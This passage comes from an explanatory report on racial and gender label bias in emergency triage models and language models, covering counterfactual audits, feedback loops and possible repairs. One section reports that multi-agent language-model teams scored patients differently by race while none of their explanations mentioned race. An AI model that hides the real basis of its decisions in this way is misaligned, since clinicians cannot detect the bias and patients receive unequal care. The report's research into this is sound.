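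When the researchers changed sex only in the text of the Bordeaux records, predictions became more urgent by a net 10 points for men rewritten as women and 12 points for women rewritten as men. Sex itself can't explain why both edits made predictions more urgent, so the model must have been responding to something else about the edited records. These shifts are about ten times as large as the difference found with the full change, which makes that smaller difference harder to trust.

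Guerra-Adames and colleagues compare two versions of the same patient, one male and one female. Their test shows that the model uses the patient's sex, but it doesn't show whether the model learned this from bias or from need. They argue that differences in how ill men and women are can't explain the result, because both versions are equally ill, but such differences could still have affected what the model learned in training. If men in the training records were sicker than women with similar notes, the model would have learned to score men as more urgent, and would do so for the male version of every record.

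In the Bordeaux records, changing the patient's sex had a clear effect on predictions only for patients whom female nurses had triaged. This makes bias somewhat more likely, because if the cause were illness missing from the notes, the effect would probably not depend on who did the triage. But male nurses had triaged far fewer patients, so the estimates for their patients are less certain.

The researchers also retrained the model on Boston records with all references to sex removed. The original model had scored men as more urgent than women by an average of 0.033 of a level. Retraining reduced the difference to 0.0005, too small to distinguish from zero, and the model's scores agreed slightly better with the nurses'. One would expect this if the remaining text contained few proxies for sex. The records used by a working triage tool would contain more, because the tool would also have to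 handle pregnancies and prostate problems. The notes in the experiment were also hospital discharge notes with some sections removed, rather than a nurse's triage notes. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment in Bordeaux.

Equal average predictions also don't mean the new model is right. If the men in this sample needed care more urgently than the women, removing sex could have hidden a real difference.

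### Why accuracy on held-out records cannot reveal label bias

Developers usually test a model on records they set aside before training, to check whether it has learned general patterns or only memorized its training data. But nurses gave the scores in those records too, so the scores contain the same bias. A model that copies the bias will seem more accurate than one that corrects it.

The table shows this for the urgent patients in the example with biased scores. Each model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and either the recorded score or the patient's actual need.

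| Model | Prediction, W | Prediction, B | Error against records | Error against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | 80% | 70% | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| Race-blind | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Recognizes every urgent patient | 100% | 100% | 0.250 | 0 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two error columns. A developer with access only to the records would choose the model that uses race and reject the one that is right about every urgent patient. Collecting more held-out records would make the estimates more precise but would not change the order.

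Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, a higher value of an additional input makes the recorded label more likely but the true outcome less likely, or the reverse. Under fairly general conditions, leaving that input out improves predictions of the true outcome but worsens predictions of the label. The same holds if the input is related to the label but not to the true outcome, as race is in this example. If race carries real information about need that the other inputs miss, including it could improve predictions of need. Developers can't tell from the records which case applies, because that depends on true need, which the records don't directly measure.

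The same problem affects comparisons with human performance. In Bordeaux, the model's agreement with the recorded scores was 0.718 on a scale where 1 is perfect, within the range that other studies report for agreement between human experts. This shows that the model reproduces nurses' scoring well, including any habits that disadvantage some patients.

### When a tool's suggestions become the next labels

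Once a hospital uses a triage tool, the tool can affect the records used to train its next version. A nurse sees the tool's suggested score before choosing one. If she accepts it, the record shows the tool's score as if it were her own.

This can make a small bias larger. In the example with biased scores, among patients with a 60 percent chance of needing urgent care, nurses working alone give a high-acuity score to 54 percent in group W and 46 percent in group B. A tool that has race as an input and a cutoff of 50 percent suggests a high-acuity score for all of these patients in group W and none in group B. If nurses accept the suggestion half the time and otherwise score as before, the recorded rates become 77 and 23 percent. The difference grows from 8 points to 54, and the next model will learn from these records.

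Even without a cutoff, a tool can slow improvement. Suppose that better training leads nurses to recognize 80 percent of urgent patients in both groups, but the tool still recommends high-acuity scores for only 70 percent of urgent patients in group B, the rate in its old training data. If nurses follow the tool half the time, the recorded rate for group B is 75 percent. After the tool is retrained on those records, the recorded rate rises to 77.5 percent, so the old bias fades over several versions.

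TriageGO avoids the most direct form of this loop because its developers trained it on what happened to patients rather than on nurses' scores. An indirect form remains possible. If the tool recommends too low an urgency level for a patient, she may wait longer, get fewer tests and go home. Her record then shows no admission, which seems to confirm the low estimate. The Johns Hopkins records that Teeple and colleagues used may already reflect some of this influence, since the visits date from October 2016 to October 2017 and the hospital began using TriageGO in October 2016.

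These loops follow from how the models work, but their size is unknown. It depends on how often nurses accept suggestions and whether they correct the tool's mistakes more often for one group than another. A hospital could measure this by having nurses enter their own score before they see the suggestion, and recording both scores.

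## Language models asked to triage

The models in the previous section learned from hospitals' past decisions. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from books, journals and websites, and their developers then tune them on example answers and ratings. Hospitals rarely publish triage scores or local scoring habits, so nurses' scores can be only a tiny part of that text. If such a model scores Black and White patients differently, the cause is probably something else, perhaps medical writing about who gets which disease, general writing about different groups, or the later tuning. These models therefore give some idea of which gaps can arise without nurses' scores.

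### The counterfactual test

To look for gaps, researchers use the same kind of test as in the Bordeaux study, copying a case and changing only the patient's group. A model might read that a 58-year-old White woman has pressure in her chest and a heart rate of 104, then read the same text with "Black" in place of "White". If f(x, g) is the triage level the model gives a patient with clinical details x and group g, the test asks whether

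f(x, W) = f(x, B).

The two versions differ only in the changed words, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from those words. Matched patients in hospital records can differ in other ways too.

Suppose the two scores differ in 12 of 100 pairs, and the group B version gets the less urgent score in 8 of the 12. The flip rate is then 12 percent, the direction is 2 to 1 against group B, and the net effect is 4 pairs in 100. The flip rate alone is a poor measure of bias, because models also change their answers for trivial reasons. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave each patient an invented first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 12.0 percent of its scores when the study switched both name and gender, and 9.9 percent when it only swapped the name for another typical of the same gender and race. Most of the flips in the first test probably have little to do with gender, so the direction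 matters more than the flip rate.

The test can't establish which of two answers is right. Identical text may not mean identical need. Because of errors in pulse oximeters, for example, a Black patient may be sicker than a White patient with the same reading, so a slightly more urgent score for the Black patient could be correct. The test also leaves the rest of the record unchanged, whereas real patients from different groups differ in address, insurance and the words staff use about them. Written cases omit much of what a triage nurse sees, such as how hard the patient is working to breathe.

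### Race: usually the opposite of the hospital gap

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took cases from the small public sample of the Boston records and wrote 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. These are the average ESI levels for four of the 12 groups, where a lower number is more urgent:

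| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |

Five of the seven models gave Black men more urgent scores than White men, the opposite of the gap in hospital records. GPT-4o-mini scored Black men almost half a level more urgent than White men, while nurses in the VA study scored Black men 0.08 of a level less urgent. Lee and colleagues' averages show White men as the least preferred group in only three of the seven models, including a tie with Asian men in Claude 3 Sonnet, although they write that this was true of every model.

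The widest gaps also seem to come from the fewest patients. The researchers report 2,280 scenarios, made from 190 patients in 12 versions each. Because ESI levels are whole numbers, an average over 190 patients can take only certain values. The published averages for the two Claude models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini don't match those values but fit samples of 42 to 65 patients. The three models whose averages fit 190 patients had small racial gaps.

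Larger tests have found similar results. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended urgent care more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

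In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested five open models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) on 120 Boston cases. Changing the patient's race from White to Black altered 6.2 to 10.6 percent of scores. When a score changed, the Black version was usually rated more urgent, by 63 cases to 26 in Phi-4 and 99 to 11 in Llama.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a team of models would correct this. Each team had five copies of one model, called agents, which first answered separately and then read one another's answers over two rounds. A final step turned their answers into one decision. They tried four team designs. In three, each agent read all the others, its two neighbors in a ring, or only the one before it in a chain. In the fourth, one central agent read the rest. In all 20 combinations of model and design, the team's decisions were more urgent on average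 for the versions with Black patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. This is good evidence that discussion doesn't remove a bias every agent shares, though the 20 results aren't independent because every team saw the same 120 cases.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that each model has at least one design that amplifies its gap, but chance could explain this. The design can't affect the agents' answers until they read one another's, yet Mistral's gap before that point ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 of a level across the four designs. This spread is larger than any increase the researchers attribute to a design.

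Two further results suggest the gap would be hard to notice in use. Removing every mention of race before the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the agents' earlier scores already reflected race. When the researchers asked Qwen3 and Mistral agents to explain themselves, the team's decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Leaving race out of the case from the start does close this gap, because the two versions are then identical.

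A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, found no significant effect of race or gender, although the system undertriaged 52 percent of the true emergencies, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the test used 60 scenarios in 16 versions each, and that three physicians decided how urgent each case was. With 960 answers, the study could easily have missed gaps as small as those in the team experiment.

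Nobody has established why the gap usually favors Black patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that tuning meant to make models safe may have overcorrected. Medical text could also be the cause, since it reports higher rates of some serious illnesses among Black patients. Comparing each model before and after tuning would help separate these explanations.

Such a model would not reliably offset nurses' bias. It raises scores because of a label and doesn't identify which patients nurses would have undertriaged, so some of the extra urgency would go to people who didn't need it. Wang and colleagues similarly object that care would then depend on who patients are instead of what they need.

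### Gender: sometimes the same direction as hospitals

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three newer models the same description of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, varying only the stated age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

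| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. A tumor can cause this, as can idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises for no apparent reason. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Wong argues that the models attributed young women's symptoms to IIH and then treated the case as less urgent. This would explain why the gap disappeared at 65, an age at which Gemini never named IIH.

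But the diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old, but for the men it nearly always listed a possible mass as well. It named IIH for 87 percent of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini mentioned a possible mass for 87 percent of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them there. To test whether the diagnosis affected triage, Wong would have had to vary it while keeping gender fixed.

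Gender is evidence about which disease this patient has, but Wong argues that it isn't evidence about urgency, because idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) can permanently damage sight and the symptoms need prompt investigation whatever the cause. That argument is reasonable, but no clinicians scored the case for comparison, and many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment also called it urgent. The 30 answers per version are repeated attempts at one case, so they can't show how often this happens with other symptoms.

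Young and Matthews covered far more cases, with 9,346 pairs from the Boston records. Two of their five models undertriaged the female version more often than the male one, by 2.15 to 1 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.34 to 1 in Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 showed no clear direction. Nemotron-3-Super changed 43.8 percent of its scores but undertriaged the male version only slightly more often than the female one.

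They describe these effects as much larger than the one in the Bordeaux study, but they compare a ratio of flips with a difference in percentages. On a common scale, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in a net 4.4 percent of pairs, and Gemini did so in a net 1.7 percent. The Bordeaux model's net difference was between 1.1 and 2.2 percent. A general-purpose model can therefore have a gender gap at least as large as that of a model trained on hospital scores.

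The gap was widest for chest pain, as it was in nurses' decisions. DeepSeek undertriaged the female version in 91 chest pain pairs and the male version in 10. A model could learn this pattern from medical text without seeing any triage scores, because heart attacks are more common in men at most ages. Age had a different effect from the one in Wong's test. Gemini-3-Flash undertriaged men slightly more often than women among patients under 45, but undertriaged women 2.13 times as often as men among those aged 65 and over. Results from one symptom or one model are therefore a poor guide to others.

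DeepSeek passed another common check despite its gap. Among patients it gave the same score, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. If the model undertriages women, the women at each score should be sicker than the men and admitted more often. But physicians in Boston also admitted women less often than similar men. If that reflects bias, the two errors could cancel out and make the scores look fair.

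### Details that shift the score

Details that act as proxies for a patient's group can also affect a language model's scores. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added sentences about 32 such details to 220 cases from the public Boston sample and asked GPT-4o-mini for a score. Each detail had a favorable and an unfavorable version, such as private insurance and no insurance. For three-quarters of the details, the two versions produced significantly different average scores. These differences are not necessarily errors, because some of the sentences, such as one about a hospital discharge in the past two weeks, may be medically relevant.

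A case detail such as arrival by ambulance could create a racial gap in the model's scores. The model scored patients who came by ambulance as more urgent, and at the same nurse-assigned level, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive that way. If arriving by ambulance made the score half a level more urgent and White patients were 10 percentage points more likely to do so, their scores would be 0.05 of a level more urgent on average. This gap would be about as large as the one favoring Black patients in the team experiment, but in the opposite direction. A test that changes only the race label would miss it, because the patient arrives the same way in both versions of a case.

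*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* reports a similar test of ten open models, using 352 children's visits. The researchers added one phrase at a time and told the models to ignore such details. Scores still changed in 16 percent of comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and 41 percent for both GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma-27B-IT, so neither larger size nor medical training guaranteed stable scores. In Young and Matthews's test, an instruction to use only clinical facts raised Mistral-Small-3.2's flip rate from 12.7 to 34.3 percent.

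Because almost any added phrase changes some scores, the useful comparison is between two phrases. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Added phrase | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Needs an interpreter | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| Stable housing | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| White | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Black | 8.5% | 10.5% |

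The model rated children who needed an interpreter as more urgent, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that nurses undertriaged children from Spanish-speaking families more often. The model's scores for White and Black children hardly differed.

Unlike the tests above, a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* compared models' answers with what later happened to the patients, so it can show whether a changed answer was worse for the patient. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired emergency patients from Stanford and Beth Israel who had looked similarly ill at first, then asked three open models which patient was more likely to deteriorate. All three did well above chance until the researchers added details such as frequent emergency visits or past psychiatric emergencies.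 The models then more often gave lower priority to the patient who did deteriorate.

This is stronger evidence of harm than a flip because it uses a later outcome, although the university's account gives no effect sizes. It is less clear that stigmatizing wording was the cause, because the paired phrases also differed in medical content. The researchers compared "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and only the second mentions illness. Likewise, a patient who used heroin today is in a different medical situation from one on maintenance therapy. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one stigmatizing sentence in a clinical note could change models' decisions, which supports the idea that wording matters.

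### How nurses' scores get back in

A general-purpose model starts out with little exposure to nurses' triage scores, but developers can introduce those scores by using them to choose a model or to teach it.

Young and Matthews measured how well each model agreed with the Boston nurses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two models that agreed most, Gemini-3-Flash (0.598) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.535), were also the two that undertriaged women. With only five models this could be a coincidence, but a hospital that picked the model closest to its nurses would have picked one with a clear gender gap. The racial gap in the team experiment also didn't show up in accuracy, since each model's average error against nurses' scores was almost the same for the Black and White versions.

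An alternative is to use labels that experts have agreed on. Lee and colleagues compared three sets of labels: the Boston nurses' scores, practice cases from the ESI handbook, and a Korean dataset with a similar five-level scale. Three experts had relabeled the Korean cases in hindsight. The table shows agreement on the same scale as above.

| Method | Boston nurses | Korean experts | Handbook cases |
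|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.599 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 0.386 | 0.598 | 0.909 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 0.366 | 0.645 | 0.828 |
| GPT-4o, shown 40 similar past cases | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on past cases | 0.595 | 0.621 | 0.724 |

The choice of labels changes which model looks better. GPT-4o agrees clearly more than o3-mini with the Boston nurses, but less with the Korean experts. Asking GPT-4o to reason made it agree much less with the nurses but no less with the experts. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, suggests that errors in the nurses' scores may partly explain this, and recommends the Korean dataset as the reference when results conflict. The Korean cases also contain more information than the Boston ones, including a nurse's diagnosis,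 so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference. The Korean records can't show whether a model treats Black and White Americans alike, which would take expert-agreed labels for American patients.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to teach a model from past cases. Fine-tuning trains the model further on those cases, adjusting it to match nurses' scores. The other method leaves the model unchanged but shows it 40 similar cases, with their scores, each time it triages a patient. The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with the Boston nurses from 0.562 to 0.654, and reduced the share of patients it scored as less urgent than the nurses had from 32 to 14 percent. If nurses had undertriaged some of the patients in those examples, the model could copy their mistakes. Lee and colleagues ran their race and sex comparisons without the examples, so their results don't show whether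 this happens.

The audit of children's triage comes closest to a test of fine-tuning. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with nurses' scores, adding a phrase changed 5.3 percent of the model's scores, down from 16.0 percent. The model still responded to new information, rating every case as more urgent when they added that the child was having a seizure.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the nurses' bias. The training cases consisted of clinical details such as the complaint, vital signs and medical history, with no separate entry for race or insurance. The model could therefore have learned to ignore an added phrase about race while still learning any bias linked to how staff wrote the notes. To find out, researchers would need to compare its scores before and after fine-tuning for real, equally ill Black and White children.

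## Ways to repair the label or the model

Developers who suspect that their labels are biased can choose other labels, correct the existing ones, or change the model. Most of these repairs require information about patients' need for care that the nurse's score doesn't contain, and they are limited by the quality of that information.

### Predicting what happened to the patient

TriageGO, the race-blind tool that Johns Hopkins developed, learns from patients' later outcomes instead of nurses' scores. These outcomes are admission, intensive care or death, and surgery or another procedure. Brooks describes how the tool works in practice in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. Its developers fit the model separately to each hospital's past visits. Nurses collect the same information as before. After a nurse enters it and leaves the screen,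 the tool recommends a level from 1 to 5 and lists the main reasons. She can accept the recommendation or change it, but most hospitals let her move it only one level up or down.

This repair assumes that the outcomes reflect need more evenly than the scores do. Death probably does, but the Boston records also show a racial gap in admission. A tool that relies heavily on admission may therefore replace one biased label with another.

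Even a label based on critical treatment may not help much. In the earlier example where physicians shared the nurses' bias, they gave critical treatment to 82 percent of urgent patients in group W and 72 percent in group B. A model trained on treatment would therefore learn the same 10-point difference as one trained on the nurses' scores. But it would not learn the nurses' overtriage, because nobody who could safely wait received critical treatment.

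Outcomes also leave out some kinds of need. A patient with a kidney stone may need pain relief quickly but is unlikely to die, enter intensive care or stay overnight. Developers must also decide how to turn several probabilities into one triage level. A 2 percent risk of death and a 60 percent chance of admission could each justify a level 2 score, depending on the cutoffs they choose.

According to Brooks, the Hopkins hospitals have identified critically ill patients better since they introduced the tool in 2017, and have assigned fewer patients to triage level 3 and more to levels 4 and 5. Those results describe accuracy across all patients together. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a similar project at 21 Kaiser Permanente sites in northern California. The project's developers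 plan to check the inputs for bias and favor models with the least biased ones. This is sensible, but a model with unbiased inputs can still learn a biased outcome.

### Comparing candidate labels

AEquity, a method that Gulamali and colleagues published in 2025, uses a small sample of records to help developers choose which outcome to use as a model's label. If a candidate label is "high cost", for example, the method separates high-cost Black patients from high-cost White patients. For each group, it trains a small neural network, called an autoencoder, to compress each patient's data and then reconstruct it. The reconstructions improve as the network trains on more patients, and the method uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many records a model would need to learn the group's patterns. If the two estimates differ widely, the label is probably selecting different kinds of patients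 in each group. Developers then choose the label with the smallest difference between the estimates.

Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the health cost data, where Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown which label was fairer. They used 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available. When total cost defined the high-risk patients, one group needed an estimated 1.4 times as many records as the other (a difference of 0.47 on a log2 scale). When the number of active chronic illnesses defined them, the groups did not differ significantly. The method could therefore identify the fairer label from a small sample. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed on every label, though least on chronic illness.

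The researchers did not test AEquity on triage scores, where it could choose the wrong label. It checks whether patients with the same label are similar, but label bias occurs when patients with the same need get different labels. In the biased-scores example, 70 percent of group W's high-acuity patients and 75 percent of group B's need urgent care, so the two sets are fairly similar. In the lower-need example, nurses score everyone by the same standard, but the figures are 70 and 57 percent. A method that looks for similarity could therefore accept the biased scores and reject the fair ones.

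Developers can also use AEquity to decide when to collect more records from one group. In chest x-rays, collecting data this way reduced the difference in AUC between Black and White patients by between 29 and 96.5 percent, depending on the condition. Black patients did not always benefit: for pneumonia, the difference shrank only because the AUC for White patients fell from 0.67 to 0.65, while the AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.64. Adding records with biased labels would not repair those labels. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a distorted label has to be replaced with a trustworthy one, which takes expert time and money.

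### Scores from experts and from fixed rules

Experts could provide such labels by re-scoring past visits, as three did for the Korean cases used to test language models. Their scores would still depend on what staff recorded, and at five minutes a visit, re-scoring all 425,000 stays in the Boston records would take about 35,000 hours. A more realistic plan is to have experts score a random sample from each group, then use those scores to test a model or estimate how often nurses make mistakes.

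A computer can apply fixed rules to every visit at almost no cost. Romero Milà and colleagues, who found that lower-risk White patients got the benefit of the doubt more often than similar Black and Hispanic patients, also estimated the effect of replacing nurses' scores with rule-based ones. They project that the average stay would become 1.0 to 4.6 percent longer, or about 3 to 14 minutes for a five-hour stay. This estimate does not come from a trial. In a working department, nurses might override the rules, and patients who moved down the queue might leave.

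Rules would also remove some scores that nurses had good reason to give. In the earlier invented example, nurses gave high-acuity scores to 353 lower-risk patients, 200 of them White and 153 Black. Strict rules would withdraw all of these scores, including those given to patients whom nurses had correctly suspected of being seriously ill. Rules that set only a minimum score would keep these scores, but also the gap between White and Black patients. A hospital could instead encourage nurses to give high-acuity scores to lower-risk Black patients as often as to lower-risk White patients. In this example, that would add 47 high-acuity scores and lengthen the wait for some patients already in the high-acuity queue.

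Better training and feedback could improve the scores that nurses assign. Brooks cites research showing that regular education makes triage more accurate. Dana Sax, who led the California study, suggests showing nurses more of the patient's history, such as high-risk medicines and recent intensive care. Jeremiah Hinson, one of TriageGO's developers, told Brooks that emergency staff rarely find out what happened to their patients, and that nurses should hear when someone they scored as a 4 soon went to intensive care. But feedback might not help every group equally, because nurses can learn that they missed a heart attack only if somebody later diagnosed it.

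### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know how often nurses make each kind of mistake can estimate need from the recorded scores. As before, a group's recorded rate, *r*, depends on the share *p* who need urgent care, the share *s* of those patients who get a high-acuity score (the hit rate) and the share *f* of the rest who get one (the false-alarm rate):

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*).

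Subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the true rate:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table applies this formula to the biased-scores example, in which 30 percent of each group needs urgent care.

| Group and source of the error rates | Recorded rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, true error rates | 34.5% | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| B, true error rates | 28.0% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
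| B, with group W's error rates | 28.0% | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| W, critical treatment as the standard | 34.5% | 87.8% | 17.1% | 24.6% |
| B, critical treatment as the standard | 28.0% | 87.5% | 11.6% | 21.6% |

The formula removes the gap when developers use the right error rates. If they assume that nurses make mistakes at the same rates with both groups, the formula attributes the whole gap to a difference in need and gives 20 percent for group B. That figure is correct only in the lower-need example, which has the same recorded rates as this one.

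In the last two rows, the standard for who needed urgent care is the physicians' own biased treatment decisions, so the corrected rates equal the share of each group that physicians treated. The correction is only as good as the standard used to measure the errors. The formula also needs separate error rates for each group, so rates for the whole hospital aren't enough.

Small samples add uncertainty. If experts identified 150 urgent patients in group B and found that nurses had given 70 percent of them a high-acuity score, the 95 percent interval for the hit rate would run from about 63 to 77 percent. The corrected rate could be anywhere from 27 to 34 percent, even if the other figures were known exactly.

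The same formula can correct a model's predictions. Among patients with a 50 percent chance of needing urgent care, a model that uses race predicts a high-acuity score for 47.5 percent in group W and 40 percent in group B. Correcting for each group's error rates brings both predictions to 50 percent. Developers need to know each patient's group to do this, at least during training. If they correct the training targets first, the finished model may not need race as an input.

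This correction works only if a group's error rates are the same for every kind of patient. Suppose that half of group B's patients with chest pain need urgent care, but nurses recognize only 50 percent of those who do and wrongly flag the usual 10 percent of those who don't. The recorded rate of urgent need is then 30 percent. Correcting it with the group's average hit rate of 70 percent gives 33 percent, well below the true 50. The correction helps least where nurses miss the most patients. Using separate error rates for each complaint would solve this, but experts would have to review many more visits to estimate them.

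### Leaving race out or keeping it

The simplest change to a model is to leave out race. Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, reports that TriageGO's developers did this to keep the tool from learning biased patterns from past decisions and applying them to new patients. As the earlier examples showed, this removes a gap only if the other inputs contain no proxies for race and no biased judgements.

Hinson also acknowledges that predictions may be less accurate for a group whose medical histories are less complete. His team therefore checks accuracy by group each time it deploys the tool, and he says accuracy was equal across groups at the Hopkins hospitals. This check can help find incomplete inputs, but it can't reveal bias in the outcomes the model learned to predict.

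Keeping race as a model input can make predictions fairer if one group's histories are less complete. Suppose that groups W and B each have 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have heart disease. In both groups, 20 percent of patients with heart disease need urgent care, compared with 5 percent of the others. Staff have recorded the disease for 360 of the 400 patients in group W but only 240 in group B. Among patients with no recorded disease, 5.9 percent in group W and 8.2 percent in group B need urgent care, because more of group B's patients have unrecorded heart disease. A race-blind model gives all of these patients a risk of 7.1 percent, which is too low for group B. A model that includes race can learn that patients with no recorded disease have a higher risk in group B than in group W.

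In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults. A reported family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants than for White participants. A model that left out race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

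Their argument relies on a trustworthy outcome. If nurses' scores are the label, a model with race as an input can learn both that Black patients' histories are less complete and that nurses give Black patients less urgent scores. These two patterns shift the prediction in opposite directions, and the developer sees only their combined effect. Keeping race is therefore easier to defend in a model that predicts death than in one that predicts triage scores.

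### Calibrating the model for every group

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the recorded rates. For example, hospitals admitted 20 percent of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20 percent chance of admission. Multicalibration requires this match, within a set margin, in many groups at once, including combinations such as Black women over 65.

A fixed margin allows larger relative errors where an outcome is less common. If a model predicts 15 percent for patients whose recorded rate is 10 percent, it is 5 points too high, which is half of the recorded rate. If it predicts 55 percent for patients whose recorded rate is 50 percent, it is also 5 points too high, but this is only a tenth of the recorded rate. Staff might reasonably learn to distrust predictions for the first set of patients. In *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* (2023),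 La Cava, Lett and Wan therefore limit the relative error. In each group and each band of predictions, they require that

|recorded rate − average prediction| / recorded rate ≤ α,

where α is the largest relative error they allow. Their method starts with a finished model, looks for groups and bands that break the limit, and moves those predictions towards the recorded rate until none are left. They tested it on admissions in the Boston records and found that it improved several measures of fairness at almost no cost in accuracy.

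Because the method treats the recorded rate as correct, it can restore a bias that a race-blind model has removed. For patients with an even chance of needing urgent care, the race-blind model in the earlier example predicts a 43.75 percent chance of a high-acuity score in both groups. The recorded rates are 47.5 percent in group W and 40 percent in group B. If α is 5 percent, the method raises the prediction for group W to at least 45.1 percent and lowers the prediction for group B to 42 percent or less. Exact calibration would restore the full gap of 7.5 points. A model that correctly gave all of these patients a 50 percent chance of needing urgent care would appear least accurate for group B, where its prediction is 25 percent above the recorded rate.

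This is not a problem if the label is right for the task, as recorded admissions are for a bed manager. Developers should calibrate a triage tool only after they have replaced or corrected the labels. In this example, the corrected rate is 50 percent in both groups, so calibration would no longer make the predictions differ between them.

### What deployed tools have shown

Yale's hospitals have provided the most direct evidence on whether a deployed tool changes triage for different groups. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compared visits before and after the hospitals introduced AI support and reported better triage and faster patient flow. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin et al., 2025) examined the effect on equity. According to AI CERTs, a training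 company, sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients.

If those figures are right, triage identified 77 more of every 1,000 Black patients with high-severity conditions than before, and 24 more of every 1,000 White patients. AI CERTs says that this narrowed the gaps where performance had been worst. The result is encouraging because it concerns the hit rate, which is central to the definition of label bias. But it is weak evidence that the tool reduced the bias, because staffing, training or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The hit rate also rises if nurses give more high-acuity scores, so a full comparison needs each group's false-alarm rate. Three of the seven authors, including the two who led the data analysis, list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the company that sells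 TriageGO. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a webinar notice from Becker's Hospital Review, already presented the improvement in equity as established.

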